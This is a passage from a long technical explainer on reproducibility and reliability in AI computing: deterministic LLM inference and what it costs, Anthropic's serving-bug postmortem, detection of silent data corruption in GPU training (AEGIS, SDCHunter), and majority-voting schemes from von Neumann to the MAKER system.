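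The lab then replaced the kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the differences, at least for this model and prompt.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly texts diverge after the first change. They ran 350 requests on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then on a busy server. In the 80 requests they plotted, the two outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch the next one usually followed almost at once. The comparison looks for exact matches, so it can't distinguish a rewording from a change of meaning.

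Sometimes the substance of the answer does change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small early rounding differences can lead reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, down different lines of thought and affect their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues cite tests of commercial models at supposedly deterministic settings, in which the gap between the best and worst possible results from repeated runs reached 70%. A typical user would notice less variation because that figure compares extremes, but it is a good reason not to rank two models by a single run.

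### The price of identical answers

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't divide the work in whichever way is fastest for each batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on one graphics processor, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version.

Developers of inference engines, the programs that run trained models on servers, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used engine. In one test, 50 trials in normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while deterministic mode always produced just one. Deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so answers are repeatable at higher temperatures. It took about 34% longer on average, and LMSYS recommended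 it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Measurements from 2026 vary widely. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic kernels add about 1.8% to the response time, with the software version held fixed. Zhao and colleagues found much larger losses with the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another popular engine. The table gives all the results as lost throughput, where throughput is the amount of text a server produces per second.

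| Measurement | Deterministic system | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | modified vLLM | about 38% |
| LMSYS | SGLang | about 26% on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang | 24% to 36%, and 56% in one mixed batch |
| *EigenAI* | its own kernels | about 2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM | up to 74% |

The two SGLang results agree fairly well. Zhao and colleagues used much larger models than LMSYS or Gond's team, and a different engine, so the table doesn't show whether model size or the engine made their losses so large. The *EigenAI* figure is an outlier, and it comes from the system's own developers.

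One request that needs a deterministic answer slows its whole batch, because every request in the batch must then use the slow kernels. Eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. The mixed batch that lost 56%, in which one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, produced 415.

Gond and colleagues avoid this by checking the text after the model writes it. Their system generates tokens at full speed, then replays a fixed number of them in a batch that always has the same size. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the replay's token at that point and generates the rest again. The check is fast because a model can process existing text far faster than it can write it token by token. In the same mixed batch, this system produced 911 tokens a second. When every request needed a deterministic answer, it redid at most 11% of the tokens.

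Zhao and colleagues use the fact that most ordinary kernels give a row the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. Their system, CoRun, reads each prompt separately and then always generates text in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. It was 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The dummy entries waste most of the work when few people use the server, so the method suits large background jobs. The evidence that its answers match is weaker than the evidence for its speed, because the test covered 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens of each answer.

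Besides varying the batch size, a server may read a long prompt in pieces or reuse work saved from an earlier request that began the same way. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a system deterministic only if none of this changes a single bit of the scores. With vLLM and SGLang in their deterministic modes, three of the four configurations tested on Llama 3.1 8B matched in every comparison. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. Many of these mismatches would never change a word of the answer, since the test compared scores and not text.

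Vosti fixes its set of kernels when the engine starts. A machine-checked proof covers how the engine schedules requests and reuses saved work, and a separate program verifies the kernels. Vosti's scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models. In a simulated session with several users, it was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic ones. The proof assumes the compiler and the graphics processor work correctly, so it doesn't protect against a defective chip.

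### What identical answers are good for

If a server is built to return the same bits for the same request, a different result means that either a part is faulty or the software has a bug. Determinism also lets engineers reproduce a strange answer long after the other requests in its batch are gone, and it lets companies training models replay a step to check for silent corruption.

Reproducible results also help with reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the better answers more likely. To do this, the program needs the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. Companies usually run the writing and the training on separate software, which rounds differently, so the training program works with slightly wrong probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab trained one model in three ways. With no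 correction for the mismatch, the model's score collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with a statistical correction, and also when the lab made the two programs match bit for bit.

Determinism does not make an answer correct. Qin and colleagues write that "a consistently incorrect implementation can still be deterministic", and give the extreme example of an engine that returns zero for every score. Even with a correct engine, a model that has learned a false date will repeat it. Asking again gives the same wrong answer, whereas with sampling another attempt may succeed. Determinism also guarantees the same answer only for identical prompts, so rewording a question may still change the answer.

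### Bugs that pass for ordinary variation

Users expect a model's answers to vary, so a fault in the servers can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse for several weeks.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

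On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who asked a question in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programs the model wrote had obvious errors.

The remaining bug was in sampling. Claude draws only from the most probable tokens, usually those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. The TPU servers used an approximate search to find them quickly. A bug in the chips' compiler made this search return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes, and the search could drop the most probable token.

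Anthropic's engineers had seen a related symptom in December 2024, when the most probable token was sometimes dropped at temperature 0. They traced it to parts of the calculation that used different precision and so ranked different tokens first. They added a workaround, which unintentionally hid the compiler bug. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, exposing the bug. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

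To a user, this bug would have looked much like harmless rounding, since both depend on batch size and change the answer from one request to the next. Anthropic writes that it couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

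An average test score can easily miss a small fault. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a fault that affects 0.8% of requests spoils half of them, lowering the score to 79.6%. With 1,000 new questions in each test, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. For the fall to be even twice the typical chance difference between two tests, engineers would need about 80,000 questions before the fault and 80,000 after it. With a deterministic server, they could resend 1,000 saved prompts and compare the new answers with the old ones. About eight requests would encounter the fault, and the comparison would show any change in their answers.

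Anthropic could not easily have used this method everywhere. It runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the guarantees of Vosti and CoRun apply only to one kind of hardware and one version of the software. A harmless update could change many answers at once. Anthropic instead developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate search with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

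## What does silent corruption do to AI training, and how is it caught?

Training a language model can occupy thousands of GPUs for months, and every step builds on the one before, so a wrong value can affect everything that follows. But training also tolerates a lot of numerical noise. A wrong value may do no harm, and the engineers may never learn that a GPU is defective.

### How one wrong value reaches every GPU

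A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model predicts pieces of text and the software calculates the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were. The backward pass then calculates the gradient, which shows for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, a routine called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

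In a large run, many GPUs hold copies of the same weights and work on different texts. They average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. If one GPU calculates a wrong gradient, the average is wrong and every copy receives the same wrong update, so comparing the copies afterwards doesn't reveal the mistake.

The effect on the average depends on which bit flips. Models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the number's scale, and seven bits for its digits. Suppose 10,000 GPUs each calculate a gradient of 0.001 for the same weight, and a bit flips on one of them. A flip in the digits changes that GPU's value by at most half. A flip in the middle of the exponent can turn it into 0.256, which raises the average by 2.6%. A flip in the highest exponent bit turns it into about 3 × 10³⁵, which raises the average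 to about 3 × 10³¹.

Most training programs guard against huge gradients by clipping, which scales the whole gradient down if its length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) exceeds a limit. But if a gradient value is 3 × 10³¹, its square is too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so the calculated length is infinite. Dividing the limit by infinity gives a scaling factor of zero, which wipes out the gradient. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe this effect in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* and expect that in a distributed run it would waste every GPU's work for that step. When they turned clipping off, a single corrupted gradient stopped training for good, because the optimizer divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Once that size was infinite, every later update was zero.

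### Training on defective machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real faults using 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on the same data on both. The software gave identical results on all healthy machines, so any difference came from a fault.

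On the worst server, about 2.9% of the values calculated by the attention layers, which relate each word to the words before it, were wrong in the forward pass. Three servers produced no errors in that experiment. Errors came in bursts, separated by long error-free stretches.

The gradients changed little, with an error at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's length. When the team trained models from scratch, the loss on every defective server was almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's. They drifted about equally fast on servers with very different error rates. This suggests that an error pushes the model onto a slightly different path, and that the gap then grows by itself.

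Training that diverges from a healthy run doesn't always produce a worse model. The team also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an existing language model, to answer multiple-choice questions. On a reading test called CosmosQA, shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers, and training on most of the defective servers changed no more than that. On one defective server, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model got every question wrong, while the healthy server's model got 91% right. Two other servers had similar jumps earlier in the run and recovered.

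Each of these models trained entirely on one defective machine, so the share of faulty work was much higher than in a run with one bad GPU among thousands. But the models were fairly small and the runs were short, so these runs may not show everything that can go wrong in a large one.

### Which errors do harm

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training a model with 60 million weights on a healthy GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Faults in the backward pass did far more damage than faults in the forward pass, because they go directly into the weight update. The length of the gradient was normally about 2, and only backward-pass faults raised it, to between 100 and 10¹⁹ or to infinity.

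Frequency mattered too. The table shows the effect of flipping one high exponent bit in one backward-pass operation.

| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| none | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| every step | 7.38 |

Training recovers between faults if it has enough time, but in longer runs with a fault about every 100 steps, each fault set it back 30 to 40 steps on average. The team watched for a sudden change in the size of the weight updates and recomputed the step when one occurred. This slowed training by about 1%, and the final loss matched that of fault-free runs for models with up to 1.3 billion weights. But the researchers switched the fault off during the recomputation, whereas a defective GPU might repeat the error.

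Watching the loss can miss the faults with the longest-lasting effects. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of the forward pass, including attention, which compares numbers called queries and keys to work out which words matter to each other and then passes on others called values. Faults in the values caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded, while those in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training.

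Altenbernd and colleagues found forward-pass faults nearly harmless, but their fault-free runs differed from each other by about 0.006 in loss, so they could not have detected a smaller effect. Xia and colleagues compared runs whose final losses normally differed by less than 0.0005, and they corrupted 100,000 values at a time. The lasting damage Xia and colleagues found may therefore be real but small.

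To protect the backward pass, Xia and colleagues propose multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ beforehand and dividing the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. This leaves the update unchanged but makes the gradients larger while the GPU calculates them. A gradient of 0.001 becomes about 33, whose highest exponent bit is already 1. Flipping that bit would turn 0.001 into about 3 × 10³⁵, but it turns 33 into almost zero, and losing one gradient among thousands matters little. Combined with repeating the query and key calculations and checking for abnormal values elsewhere, this kept the final loss close to that of a fault-free run and slowed training by 1.7% to 6.8%. When faults were small, an alarm based on jumps in the loss was almost no better than no protection.

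Real defects usually do more than flip a single bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an Nvidia data-centre GPU and collected about 600 million wrong values. About 51% were zeros, mostly because faults in the control circuits had cancelled whole operations. Of the nonzero wrong values, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit, and exponent bits flipped least often. *LLM-PRISM* uses more than 6,000 such error patterns from a simulated Nvidia H100 so that researchers can inject more realistic faults into training.

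Training software commonly stops when a result is infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero). In the simulation by Tung and colleagues, only 1% of the wrong values were infinite or NaN. This check may catch more than 1% of faults, because one fault can produce millions of wrong values and a single NaN is enough to stop the training.

### AEGIS: checking the work as it happens

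In July 2026, the Chinese technology company ByteDance and its academic partners presented two studies of silent corruption in its training clusters. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks calculations during training. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 defective GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss, so the usual alarms would have missed the other 15.

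AEGIS detects silent corruption in two stages. A sensor quickly checks each calculation right after it finishes and may raise false alarms. A verifier later examines suspicious cases, mostly while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs. The verifier reports corruption only if two results that should be identical differ in at least one bit. The operators can then remove the GPU and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

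AEGIS found 12 of the 18 incidents by checking work that the GPUs were already repeating. To save memory, training software discards many results of the forward pass and calculates them again during the backward pass. AEGIS keeps a short fingerprint of the original result and compares it with a fingerprint of the repeat.

AEGIS also uses checksums on matrix multiplications, like those of Huang and Abraham. Ma and colleagues had tried checksums on their defective servers but could not reliably detect the errors. Rounding may be one reason. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so rounding can shift each entry by up to 1. In a row of 2,048 entries of about 300 each, these shifts typically add up to about 26. If a fault changes one entry by 10, the checksum can't distinguish the fault from rounding.

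GPUs offer a way around this because their matrix units add up the products in a 32-bit format and round to 16 bits only at the end. AEGIS calculates its checksum just before that rounding. In tests with artificial errors, it caught 98% of those as large as the typical 32-bit rounding difference. Checksums calculated after rounding did similarly well only when errors were about 10,000 times larger. The normal amount of rounding changes during training, so AEGIS raises its alarm threshold after each suspicious case and lowers it again when nothing suspicious happens.

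Attention has a checksum of its own. For each word, it uses a set of proportions that add up to 1, and the backward pass splits that word's gradient in the same proportions, so the total should stay the same. Suppose two words have gradients of 2 and 5. The 2 goes entirely to the first word, while 40% of the 5 goes to the first word and 60% to the second. The words receive 4 and 3, which still total 7. If the totals don't match, there was an error in either this step or the calculation of the proportions.

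Checksums take time, so AEGIS applies them only to a sample of the calculations. This partly explains why the checksums found fewer incidents than repeating the work did.

### SDCHunter: finding the defective GPU

The other ByteDance study, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), deals with runs in which something already looks wrong. It examined 23 defective GPUs, of which ten failed tests based on real training work and 13 came to light when they disrupted training. Some of these caused crashes that looked like software bugs. In one case, a wrong result made the sizes of two blocks of data disagree, and the program later stopped at a correct line of code. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six, at different steps. Engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a bug before they suspected the hardware.

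Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made them more often over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

The study's tool, SDCHunter, finds the defective GPU by replaying the training run in two phases. It first divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. Each half contains groups of GPUs, and each group holds a complete copy of the model, with the layers divided among its GPUs. SDCHunter fingerprints the values that the GPUs pass from one block of layers to the next and compares matching groups. If two groups disagree, a replay on spare machines can show which is wrong. This takes fewer than 100 training steps,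 and training resumes without the suspicious group within an hour.

In the second phase, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, this time fingerprinting the results of every layer. The first mismatch shows which GPU and which operation went wrong. Engineers confirm the defect by replaying the same work many times, which takes up to another hour but doesn't delay training.

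Checking everything from the start would be impractical. Zheng and colleagues found that taking fingerprints only at the handover points added 4.3% to the running time, while taking them after every operation added 684%. Heavy monitoring can also hide the fault. On two defective GPUs, the error rate fell when the engineers recorded intermediate results, probably because the recording changed the timing. One of Ma and colleagues' servers also made fewer errors when they checked its work more often.

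### Why replay needs deterministic training

A mismatch proves that a GPU is defective only if healthy GPUs would have matched exactly. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the order in which numbers are added affects rounding. For example, when a network card fails, the software may combine the gradients along a different route, which changes the loss slightly. ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their results. It does this in both normal training and replays, so that a replay repeats the original computation exactly.

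Zheng and colleagues report that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Most deterministic modes for answering users' requests had much higher overhead, probably because a server's batches change with demand, whereas a training run usually keeps the same batch size.

The replay must also use the original model, data and arrangement of work across GPUs. Rerunning one job on 64 GPUs instead of 128 changed the loss more than adding a defective GPU did. A smaller test model would need less compute but might never trigger the fault, because some of the defective GPUs failed only for certain operations or ranges of numbers.

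### How often it happens

AEGIS found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one every 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. The rate fell during the deployment, from 13 incidents in the first half to five in the second, as ByteDance removed the defective GPUs.

Meta reported six interruptions from silent corruption in the 54-day Llama 3 run. If all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout, the run used about 21 million GPU-hours. The table converts these figures to the same cluster size.

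| Count | Events | GPU-hours | Average time between events on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, all incidents | 18 | 35 million | 8 days |
| AEGIS, visible failures only | 3 | 35 million | 49 days |
| Llama 3, interruptions | 6 | 21 million | 15 days |

Meta counted interruptions, so its figure is more comparable to the three visible failures in AEGIS than to all 18 AEGIS incidents. Meta's rate is about three times the AEGIS rate of visible failures, but with so few events the difference could be chance.

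Google estimated that silent corruption would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. It used spare machines to look for corruption and replayed training deterministically to find the cause. The technical notes *Silent data corruption* point out that Google didn't explain exactly how it detected corruption, or whether it caught small errors as well as large ones. Google's figure is therefore hard to convert to a rate per chip.

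These events are rare compared with other hardware failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. Most of those failures are obvious when they happen, but a defective GPU can silently corrupt one job after another until someone removes it.

### Why the studies found few passing flips

Every GPU that AEGIS caught made errors again, seconds to days later. One passed all its tests after a restart, but the corruption returned a month later. Lei and colleagues call these faults permanent because the cause lasts, but the errors came and went, as they do with intermittent faults.

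AEGIS could have detected a transient bit flip, because its fingerprints would differ even if the error never happened again. It found none, which is reasonable evidence that such flips are rare in the calculations it checks. If they had occurred more often than about once every 12 million GPU-hours, AEGIS would probably have detected at least one. SDCHunter provides much weaker evidence on this point because it identifies a GPU by reproducing the error, and it could not reproduce an error caused by a single particle strike.

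Error correction in memory also removes many transient bit flips before they reach a calculation. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of the corruption they studied, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory that should have triggered error correction but didn't.

### What the manufacturers' tests miss

GPU manufacturers supply diagnostic programs, but estimates of the share of defective GPUs they detect vary widely. Lei and colleagues cite about 70% from ByteDance's 2025 paper, while Zheng and colleagues report 30%. When Lei and colleagues tested eight machines known to have corrupted data, the diagnostics caught two (25%) and AEGIS caught all eight.

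Much of the gap probably comes from which GPUs the researchers tested. Suppose a company buys 100 defective GPUs and the diagnostics catch 70 of them before deployment. The other 30 enter service because they passed, so the same diagnostics will catch few of them later. Lei and colleagues explain their low figure this way. A result of two out of eight is also very uncertain.

SDCHunter's score of 100% on real defects also calls for caution, because the researchers measured it on GPUs with confirmed defects. That group would have excluded any GPU whose errors no method could reproduce. SDCHunter caught 91% of the artificial faults they injected.

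Lei and colleagues replayed whole training jobs and investigated unexplained crashes to look for incidents that AEGIS had missed. They found one more defective GPU, which had made its error in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't check. But replays can easily miss a rare fault. The team trained a small model 50 times on a GPU already known to be defective, and only one run went wrong.

Like ITHICA's duplicated instructions, AEGIS's fingerprints compare two calculations on the same hardware, so they miss a fault that always gives the same wrong answer. This may partly explain why all the faults the AEGIS team reports finding were erratic. SDCHunter compares different GPUs, so Zheng and colleagues did find GPUs that failed in every replay. But SDCHunter starts only after something has gone visibly wrong. AEGIS and SDCHunter could both miss a GPU that always makes the same small mistake in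 an operation without a checksum.

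## How can voting make a reliable whole from unreliable parts?

When two groups of GPUs disagree in one of SDCHunter's replays, ByteDance's engineers need another replay to find out which is wrong. If a third group ran the same computation, a majority vote would show which group is wrong without another replay. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy, and the device or program that counts the answers is the voter.

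### Three copies and a voter

Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the answer is a single bit, so any two wrong copies agree. The vote fails if at least two copies are wrong. Exactly two can be wrong in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

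If each of three copies is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 votes. The benefit shrinks as the copies get worse, and it disappears when they are wrong half the time.

| One copy is wrong | The majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |

When p, the chance that a copy is wrong, is above one half, voting makes a wrong result more likely, and adding copies doesn't help. With 101 copies that are each wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

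The voter can fail too. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the output is wrong when the majority is right and the voter fails, or when the majority is wrong and the voter works. Together these have probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

Improving the copies cannot lower the output's error rate below the voter's. If three copies and the voter each fail 1% of the time, the output is wrong 1.03% of the time, which is slightly worse than using a single copy without a voter. Voting helps only if the voter is much more reliable than the copies.

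### Von Neumann's bundles

The mathematician John von Neumann asked what happens when no part is more reliable than the rest. He gave five lectures on the question at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. In his model, every logic gate, including those that do the voting, gives the wrong output with the same probability ε, independently of everything else.

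He began with triplication, in which three copies of a circuit feed a gate that outputs the majority of its three inputs. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the gate's output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), as with the faulty voter above. When this stage is repeated many times with ε at 8%, the error rate settles at about 11%. With ε at one sixth or more, each vote is less reliable than its inputs, and the error rate drifts towards 50%.

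A computer must also combine signals that mean different things, and then a mistake in any input may spoil the output. With three inputs, the error rate can rise from η to as much as ε + 3η. The next vote has to undo this rise, which puts a much stricter limit on ε. Von Neumann proved that his scheme of alternating computation and voting works if ε is below 0.73%, but the final answer can still be wrong up to 6% of the time. The circuit also triples in size with every step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which von Neumann noted was somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

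Von Neumann's better method carries each signal on a bundle of N wires. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes. If at most 7% are on, it means no, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. A bundle can tolerate many wrong wires, so no single gate decides the result. A single gate's error rate limits the system's reliability again only if one gate has to turn the last bundle into a single bit.

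Each operation on bundles takes two stages. In the first, separate gates combine the corresponding wires of the input bundles. This can increase the share of wrong wires, since a gate may receive a wrong wire from either bundle. The second stage, the "restoring organ", reduces that share by splitting every wire, shuffling the copies and sending them in threes to majority gates. If a share α of the wires is wrong, about 3α² − 2α³ of the outputs are wrong, plus the errors the gates add. For example, if 10% of the wires entering the restoring organ are wrong, about 3% of those leaving it are wrong, even if the gates fail 0.5% of the time.

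Without the shuffling, a majority gate might receive three copies of the same wrong wire and pass the error on. Von Neumann worried about this especially in circuits that feed their output back to their input, where the same gates could keep repeating a mistake.

Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. With bundles of these gates, the limit on ε was 1.07%. If ε is below that limit, a large enough bundle makes a malfunction as unlikely as one wants. The table gives the chance of a malfunction in one operation when each gate fails 0.5% of the time, using the corrected figures from the 2010 edition of the lectures.

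| Wires per bundle | Chance of a malfunction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 9 in 10¹⁹ |

Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every five microseconds. The computer would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Adding a quarter more wires to each bundle would make it 1,600 times as reliable. He considered such large bundles impractical with the technology of the day, but perhaps not in the nervous system, whose parts are small and numerous.

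He also admitted that real gates don't all fail independently with the same constant probability. The failure rate may depend on the inputs, on the gate's history and on which gate it is. He left that harder problem aside.

### The exact limits

Von Neumann's figures of 0.73% and 1.07% applied to his particular designs, so better designs might tolerate worse gates. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found the exact limit for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. For three-input gates, the limit is a gate error rate of one sixth. Below it, a formula can compute any function with an error rate that stays under some fixed number below one half. At one sixth or above, no design can do this for functions of enough variables.

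The reason is that a circuit must preserve information about its inputs to compute with them, and a long calculation passes that information through many noisy gates. Hajek and Weller proved that at this noise level no three-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority gate, and even a chain of majority votes eventually loses it.

The positive half of their result requires "reliably unreliable" gates, which fail with exactly the stated probability. The design repeats its votes until the error rate is close to a particular value that its computing gates depend on. If some gates are better than expected, the proof no longer applies. For gates that fail with probability at most ε, Hajek and Weller could show only that the limit lies between 8.4% and 16.7%.

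Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the exact limit to gates with any odd number of inputs k:

limit = 1/2 − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 3 this gives 1/2 − 2/(3 × 2), or one sixth. Unger, in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, later settled the case of two inputs.

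| Inputs per gate | Highest tolerable failure rate in formulas |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 27.1% |

The limits are less certain for ordinary circuits, in which one gate's output may go to several others. For three-input gates, the bounds that Evans and Schulman list put the limit between 16.7% and 21.1%. Close to any of these limits, "reliable" means only that the output is right somewhat more often than wrong.

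The problem became less urgent when digital hardware became almost free of errors, but it has returned with experimental chips that use less energy but make more errors. According to *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), training can teach language models to tolerate faulty arithmetic by using part of their capacity to correct errors. As models grow, the share of capacity left for useful work first falls, then rises beyond a critical size.

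### From gates to language models

Voting on a language model's text is harder than voting on a gate's single bit, because two correct answers to the same question may not match. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, addressed this in a 2016 proposal he called reliability amplification. He wanted to build capable AI systems out of many calls to weaker ones, but even if each call goes badly wrong only 1% of the time, the risk grows with every call. He suggested running three copies of the system, which would discuss the question, propose one action each, and then vote on which proposals they approve of. Two of the three copies would go wrong together only about three times in 10,000.

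The scheme depends on the sound copies recognising each other's good proposals. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. The copies will rarely match, so if they can't judge each other's answers, no vote can reduce the 1% risk. A series of decisions is harder still, because if the copies adopt one copy's plan and that copy later goes wrong, the other two may be unable to continue the plan.

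### One move per call

MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, avoids both difficulties by splitting a task into steps so small that each has one right answer in a fixed format. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. According to Cognizant (2025), the reasoning models of the time failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

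MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the new position, which the program puts into the next prompt. No call includes the long record of earlier moves, which tends to make models less reliable.

The program requests the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. It discards any reply that breaks the required format or runs past 750 tokens. Developers often repair malformed replies instead, but Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model gets the format wrong, its reasoning about the move has often gone wrong too.

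### How large a lead is enough

To work out how often the vote succeeds, suppose the right answer comes up with probability p and a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins, and the probability is pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. Every sequence has exactly one mirror image, so the right answer wins (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as often as the wrong one. Its chance of winning is therefore

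1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance that the whole job succeeds is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. Here is the result for 1,048,575 steps when the model is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
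| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the lead by one makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the system can handle a job about 99 times as long. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average. For k = 4, that is 4.1 votes per step, or 4.3 million calls for the whole job.

Von Neumann's redundancy also grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size, as *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) notes, but it starts from a much higher level. For an error rate of one in 100 million, which MAKER reaches with about four votes, his bundles would need some 8,000 wires. He had to vote with gates that failed as often as the rest. MAKER votes with a few lines of ordinary software, which fail so rarely that the minimum error rate they impose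 is negligible.

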